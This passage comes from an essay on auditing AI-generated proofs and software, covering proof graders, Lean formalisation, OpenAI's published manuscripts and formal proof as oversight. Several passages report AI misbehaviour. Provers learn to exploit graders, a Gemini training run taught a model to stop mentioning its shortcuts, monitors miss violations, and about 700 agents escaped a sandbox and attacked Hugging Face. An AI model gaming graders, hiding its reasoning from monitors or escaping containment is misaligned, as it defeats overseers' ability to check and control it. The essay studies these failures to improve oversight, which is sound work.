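proofs. If 1 per cent of the candidates are correct and *f* is 5 per cent, voting's result on the research lemmas means reading 68 proofs for each correct one. OSVerify reduces this to 45, and the extra training to 40. With no grader, the experts would read 100.

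OSVerify still missed 42 per cent of the wrong research proofs. These figures also depend on a well-chosen threshold, which Nie and colleagues set using solutions already known to be right or wrong. For a new kind of proof, an auditor has to estimate the threshold from examples.

The same separation can improve other graders. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues caught none of the wrong solutions in Hard2Verify when required to accept every correct one. Adding OSVerify's second stage raised this to 92.6 per cent.

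Liu also describes tests on new research. One concerned an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, checked the draft in twelve rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In another manuscript, OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews raised no objection. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the repaired version.

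Agreement among a dozen AI reviews is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But people who helped develop OSVerify chose these cases, and the cases include only errors it caught, so we can't tell from them how often it passes a wrong research paper.

Small error rates also add up. Danus, an AI system for proving theorems, builds on facts that a model has checked in prose, and one of its results depends on 499 of them. If each fact independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be 61 per cent.

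### When a grader's approval is the reward

AI developers also use graders to train provers. A prover can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, just as it can learn to exploit a bug in a kernel. If the grader accepts vague wording or a confident "by symmetry", training will encourage the prover to write that way.

A prover can exploit a grader's mistakes even without training. If a grader accepts 3 per cent of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, a prover that submits 50 wrong proofs has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Liu warns that when a system generates many lemmas, a weak grader lets false ones accumulate until they ruin the run.

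The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used a grader of this kind to train DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. DeepSeek first trained the grader on proofs that experts had marked, and used another model to check whether the faults the grader reported were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for earning high marks from the grader and for assessing its own proofs accurately. As that model improved, DeepSeek labelled difficult new proofs by grading each one many times, and trained the grader on them.

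Checking the faults that a grader reports mainly protects against reports of faults that don't exist. It doesn't help when the grader reports no fault in a wrong proof. Retraining the grader on new proofs addresses that problem and makes any one trick less likely to keep working. However, if the grader itself supplies the new labels, a proof whose only error is one it always misses will be labeled correct.

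Under this arrangement, the prover could still learn to persuade the grader rather than write correct proofs. A developer can make this less likely by having experts read some of the accepted proofs, formalising others, and testing the prover with a separate grader that played no part in its training. The developer should never use that grader to reward the prover, or the prover could learn to exploit it too.

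### Translating single steps into Lean

An auditor who can't formalise a whole proof may still be able to formalise parts of it. Two systems from 2025, Safe and ProofFlow, translate the steps of an informal argument into Lean and try to prove each one. ProofFlow first maps which steps depend on which others, so that it can give each Lean lemma the right premises.

This would have caught one of the errors in the paper behind MIP\*=RE. Lean can refute the inequality that fails when *m* = 1 without knowing anything about quantum provers:

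```lean
example : ¬ ∀ m : ℕ, 1 ≤ m →
    (1 + 1 / (100 * (m : ℝ))) * ((m : ℝ) ^ 2 + 3) ≤ ((m : ℝ) + 1) ^ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 le_rfl
  norm_num at h1
```

A refutation like this shows that either the step or its translation is wrong, and a person can usually tell which. A failed translation is much weaker evidence of an error. Mathlib may lack the concept that the step uses, or the model may write bad Lean. The step may also depend on an assumption made three pages earlier. For example, "So *p* is greater than *n*" is false for arbitrary numbers and makes sense only once the text has defined *p* and *n*. Some sentences, such as "we now turn to the second case", don't make a claim. Even if the translation is correct, the prover may fail to find a proof.

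A system's failure on a step may be only weak evidence that the step is wrong. Suppose a system fails on 30 per cent of correct steps, and a proof has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. If the system also fails on the wrong step, the auditor has about 300 failures to examine, only one of which marks an error.

Once a step has been translated and verified, nobody has to read its proof again. But the verified steps are not a random sample, because routine algebra is much easier to translate than a step that uses new definitions or several earlier results. Serious errors are probably most likely in these harder steps. The auditor also has to check that each translation is faithful and that the steps fit together.

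### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts without human authors, a large-scale test of how well proofs in ordinary language can be audited. The manuscripts were in 372 groups of related results and came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called them "raw research data" rather than polished papers.

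In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of the company's attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review. Liu reports that about five of the ten solutions turned out to be correct.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to the notes published with the October manuscripts, the results were at different stages of verification and roughly 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, add that the notes included a warning about possible problems in the results without Lean versions.

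A Lean version of a proof didn't always mean that somebody had reviewed it. Kang and Kim give the example of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's catalogue listed Lean declarations for the claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, but marked their review status as unchecked. The later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis shows that the claim is true, but not whether the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

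OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because of a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says its own audit found the problem, but Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

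Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had read them all carefully. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's models had missed. Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. The 11 papers are not a random sample, since they concern prominent problems, and at least one result, on unit distances, dates from May. Even so, the finding suggests that small or repairable errors were far more common than the withdrawals indicate. Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

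Reading the papers was slow. Buzzard looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check in Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, its reply described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". An auditor can do little with such a verdict unless it comes with a specific error that somebody can confirm.

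An auditor cannot check a proof without seeing it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

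### Asking for Lean instead

Buzzard had already stopped reading AI-written proofs in prose. In his July 2026 blog post, Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he describes receiving a 12-page PDF from a colleague on 11 July. OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the analogous rule holds for group schemes, a geometric generalisation of groups.

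Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later, the colleague wrote back that Anthropic's model Fable had formalised it in 1,076 lines. Buzzard first looked through the file for code that might damage his computer. He then checked that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated the existence of a counterexample, and that the file compiled. This took him less than five minutes. A stricter auditor would also have read the axiom report and replayed the proof.

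The check established that the counterexample exists, but not that the 12 pages were correct, because the Lean proof could have followed a different argument. Buzzard didn't need the pages to be correct, but a journal publishing them would need them to be.

Formalising can also expose errors that a reader has missed. Earlier that week, Buzzard had given the company Logos an AI-written exposition of the theory of certain group schemes. He had read it without noticing that one of its claims was false. Logos's tool reported the error and supplied an explicit counterexample.

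The formalisation took only four hours partly because the proof was short and Mathlib already had the definitions. The machine-written disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took longer to formalise. In May, the company Logical Intelligence formalised the paper's argument but assumed a theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version without that assumption. It took Sol three weeks and 1.2 million lines of Lean, about half as many as Mathlib then contained.

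## Which reasoning cannot be put into a formal calculus?

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture consisted entirely of deductions, so enough work could turn it into Lean. Other arguments are harder to put into a formal calculus, meaning a fixed system of rules such as Lean's. People say that an argument "can't be formalised" for at least four different reasons:

- The argument is deductive, but nobody has yet formalised the definitions and background theorems it needs.
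- The conclusion depends on a premise about the world or on a choice of model.
- Some step is not a deduction, but an analogy, say, or a judgement that a result is important.
- The statement is true but has no proof in the chosen system.

Adding missing background to a formal library mostly takes labour, and machines have made that work much easier, as the unit distance disproof showed. Until somebody adds it, an argument that depends on it can't be formally checked, but this is not evidence against the argument. A bigger library would not remove the other three obstacles.

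### An argument with empirical premises

Suppose an engineer argues that the cable of a lift will hold.

| Line | Can a kernel check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The cabin weighs at most 900 kg. | No. Somebody has to weigh it. |
| 2. The passengers together weigh at most 960 kg. | No. It depends on who gets in. |
| 3. So the cabin and passengers weigh at most 1,860 kg. | Yes, given lines 1 and 2. |
| 4. The cable holds any weight up to 2,000 kg. | No. The evidence is a test of similar cables. |
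| 5. So the cable will not break. | Yes, given lines 3 and 4. |

In Lean, the three empirical lines become hypotheses:

```lean
theorem cable_holds (Breaks : ℝ → Prop) (cabin people : ℝ)
    (h1 : cabin ≤ 900) (h2 : people ≤ 960)
    (h4 : ∀ weight : ℝ, weight ≤ 2000 → ¬ Breaks weight) :
    ¬ Breaks (cabin + people) :=
  h4 _ (by linarith)
```

The kernel certifies that the cable does not break if the hypotheses hold. If the cabin really weighs 1,100 kg, contrary to the hypotheses, the theorem is still correct but does not apply to this lift.

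The modelling choice is easier to miss. The expression `Breaks : ℝ → Prop` treats weight as the only thing that determines whether the cable breaks. But when a full lift accelerates upwards at 1.5 metres per second squared, the cable bears the same load as if about 2,144 kg were hanging from it at rest, so it could snap even though every weight in the argument is right. The engineer can add acceleration to the model and prove a new theorem, which Lean will check, but Lean will not detect that the model also leaves out rust.

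### Evidence, analogy and judgement

Numerical evidence is not a deduction. Wherever anyone has computed both, the estimate li(*x*) is larger than π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. A kernel can check any one of these comparisons, but it would reject the step from a million of them to "always". That conclusion is false, because J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(*x*) overtakes li(*x*) infinitely often.

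Statistics can make such a step look deductive. A kernel can check a calculation that some hypothesis is 99 per cent probable given the data, but the calculation assumes something about where the data came from, for instance that they are independent draws from one source. Kang and Kim make a similar point about machine learning. A program can check that a value follows from the recorded data, but whether the record represents the world correctly is a different kind of question.

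Analogies can be wrong and still useful. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed the members of certain larger number systems factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. This is false in many of these systems, so a kernel would have rejected the proof at that step. But Ernst Kummer's way of restoring unique factorisation became one of the foundations of modern number theory. Someone had to judge that the failed analogy was worth pursuing, and no rule of logic can justify that judgement.

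One could try to formalise the judgement itself, for example by defining an important lemma as one that at least ten later proofs cite. A program could then count the citations, but it would still be an open question whether the definition captures importance, just as it is an open question whether a formal statement is faithful.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic about what mathematics can express, but claims only that the structure of what we mean by things, even love, is expressible in principle. That may be true, yet it offers little help with the lift argument, which is easy to express but has premises that are hard to verify.

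### True statements without a proof

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and has rules a program can check. In any such system, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof.

Whether a true statement can be proved formally depends on the system, as Goodstein's theorem shows. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written using powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff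 Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove this. Ordinary set theory can, and so can Lean's logic, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic. But if Lean's logic is consistent, there are truths it can't prove either, including its own consistency.

Incompleteness can arise even in reasoning about continuous things, because the proofs themselves are discrete. Miranda suggests that it may not matter if reality is continuous, because the theorems apply to discrete systems. The suggestion has some merit, since Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. But adding the sine function makes it possible to define the integers, as the values of *x* where sin(π*x*) is 0, and incompleteness then returns.

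An auditor can't tell from a failed search that a statement is unprovable because, as Kang and Kim note, repeated failures look the same whether there is no proof or the search has not reached it yet. In practice, missing background and unfaithful statements cause far more trouble for audits than incompleteness does.

### What the proof of lean-zip covered

Software is where the gap between a theorem and the world has been easiest to observe. According to the Lean FRO, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean without human help, and the result passed the library's tests. The AI also proved the code correct. With shorter names, one of the main theorems of the result, lean-zip, has this statement:

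```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the same data back. A later version replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the user chooses.

This guarantee is useful but narrow. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that `compress` did not produce, and an attacker would send such files.

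In April 2026 the programmer behind the blog kirancodes set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. They first removed all the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looking for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, made 105,823,818 test runs, and wrote another 48 malicious files by hand. It found two faults.

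The more serious one was in the Lean runtime function that reserves memory for an array. For *n* bytes of data, it tried to reserve *n* + 24 bytes. Computers store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came out as 23. The program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them, which could overwrite other parts of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Lean 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed the fault, which was in every earlier version of Lean 4. The same request now causes an out-of-memory error.

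The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader. It requested as much memory as a file's header specified, without checking that number against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header specified several exabytes could therefore crash the program.

Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem. The theorem is about two mathematical functions, which the C++ runtime is supposed to implement. Lean's proofs assume that it does. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

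The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, which kirancodes considers the remarkable result. It is impressive, but the theorem probably explains only part of it. Lean already rules out many memory errors, with or without a proof, and the tools mainly checked for crashes rather than wrong output. The proof is much better evidence that every file survives the round trip than 105 million tests are.

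Developers can also extend a proof to cover more of the system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about the machine code of a complete Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. This kind of proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Such a proof for lean-zip would have to deal with the code that allocates memory. It would still rely on a model of the processor and of Linux, and somebody would have to establish that the real ones behave like the model.

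### What a model writes and what it does

A kernel certifies a finished proof, not the process that produced it. This is no loss for a formal proof, but it matters when the output is only a short answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, conjectures that models learn to guess and check because they receive the same reward for a correct final answer whether they derived it or searched for it.

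To find out how a model reached an answer, people usually read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. This record can be unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

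The model mostly learned to mention its shortcuts less often rather than to take fewer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

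In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty seems to be the cause. But this was a small run, not part of any released model, and the effect may not always be so large. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded written reasoning while training some of its models, and its analysis included evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

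A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that leaving out a hint need not make the reasoning false, because the hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, other measures classified as faithful more than half of the explanations that had been labelled unfaithful for omitting a hint.

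A plausible explanation can also mislead the reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. The first model missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of records is not public. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

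An auditor can ignore the chain of thought when a mathematical proof is formal, but an informal argument still needs to be checked, however tidy the chain of thought is. A model's output may state that every case was verified when it was not.

### Formal proof as a way to oversee AI

Some researchers want to use this independence from the model's own account much more widely. Miranda proposes formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose output is too long or difficult for people to check directly. People would check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that most readers can't follow.

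de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, makes a related case for programs. AI agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler of 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000, and it can compile a working Linux system. De Moura's complaint is that nobody was formally verifying software like this, although AI was producing it at astonishing speed.

Miranda's colleagues had objected to relying on AI output in general because people skim it, trust it and end up confident about things they don't understand. Miranda accepts that this danger remains. But people now have to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which is a much smaller task than following the proof.

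The reply is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem but less so for software. The round-trip theorem is three lines long, and most readers would not notice that it leaves out malicious files. The difficulty is greater with an AI agent, because "the agent never reveals private data" has no standard definition. An auditor would have to decide what counts as private and which of the agent's actions could reveal it. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

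### The argument from logical form

Kang and Kim argue that safety is harder to certify than mathematics because the two kinds of claim have different logical forms. A claim of the form "there is a *w* that passes this check" is called Σ₁ (sigma-one), where the check is one that a program can always finish. A single example settles it. "This theorem has a proof" is Σ₁, and the example is the proof. A claim of the form "every *w* passes this check" is Π₁ (pi-one), and no finite list of examples settles it. Safety is Π₁:

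$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Here Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) means that the program *P*, running on the input *x*, does something forbidden within *s* steps.

Their example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox that it had tested and validated. The sandbox had only a restricted link to the internet, through the package registry that supplied the agents with software. The agents escaped through the registry, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The sandbox tests had covered many cases, but not the combination of flaws that the agents found.

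A better tester can't close this gap completely, because no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. For any program *E*, we can build a new one that runs *E* in isolation and then does something forbidden if *E* stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when *E* stops, so a perfect safety tester could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

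Kang and Kim extend this to an AI that proposes attacks for a checker to try. Suppose the AI declares a program safe after some number of failed attempts. However good the AI is, it must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, one could list those in a table and consult the table first, which would give a perfect tester, which is impossible.

Real computers have far too many states for a tester to examine them all. Examining every state is possible in principle because memory is finite, but a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states.

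Kang and Kim themselves give a better reply, which is that Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program can still have a proof of safety. For example, a program might store a number that starts at 0, increases by either 2 or 4 at each step depending on the input, and must never be 7. Testing can cover only some of the infinitely many sequences of inputs. But 0 is even, adding 2 or 4 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so the program is safe for all of them. The property "the number is even" is an invariant, like *Inv* in the TLA+ proof of Peterson's algorithm.

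The contrast between safety and mathematics is weaker than Kang and Kim's title suggests, because they compare the *safety* of a program with the *provability* of a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is itself a Π₁ claim, like the claim that a sandbox is safe. It states that no choice of *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* solves the equation, and testing a billion exponents would not have proved it, just as testing a sandbox doesn't prove it safe. The claim "this sandbox has a proof of safety" is Σ₁, like "Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof".

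Their argument shows that a clean test record is not a proof, and that nobody should treat an AI's failure to break a system as one. However, it doesn't establish that formal proof is suited to mathematics but unsuited to security.

The more important difference is what remains uncertain after a proof. Kang and Kim list four conditions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The logic is consistent.
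- The definitions express what people mean by safety.
- The model matches the system that is actually running.

Consistency is enough for the second condition because a false safety claim has a counterexample, consisting of a particular input and number of steps. The logic could prove the counterexample correct by carrying out the calculation, so if it also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent.

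Pure mathematics shares the first three conditions but not the last, because it has no deployed system for the model to match. Lean-zip's runtime fault was a mismatch between model and system. According to Kang and Kim, so was the July escape. The tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof of safety for that model would not have prevented the escape.

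One reasonable way to use formal proof in overseeing AI is therefore to prove properties of the sandbox that contains the model, rather than of the model itself. Kang and Kim recommend designing such a system so that it can be proved safe before it is deployed. A sandbox is usually much smaller than the AI it holds, and "no data leaves except through this channel" is easier to define than "the AI behaves well". Somebody still has to check that the proof covers every channel on the real machine, and an AI trying to escape will look for any it omits.
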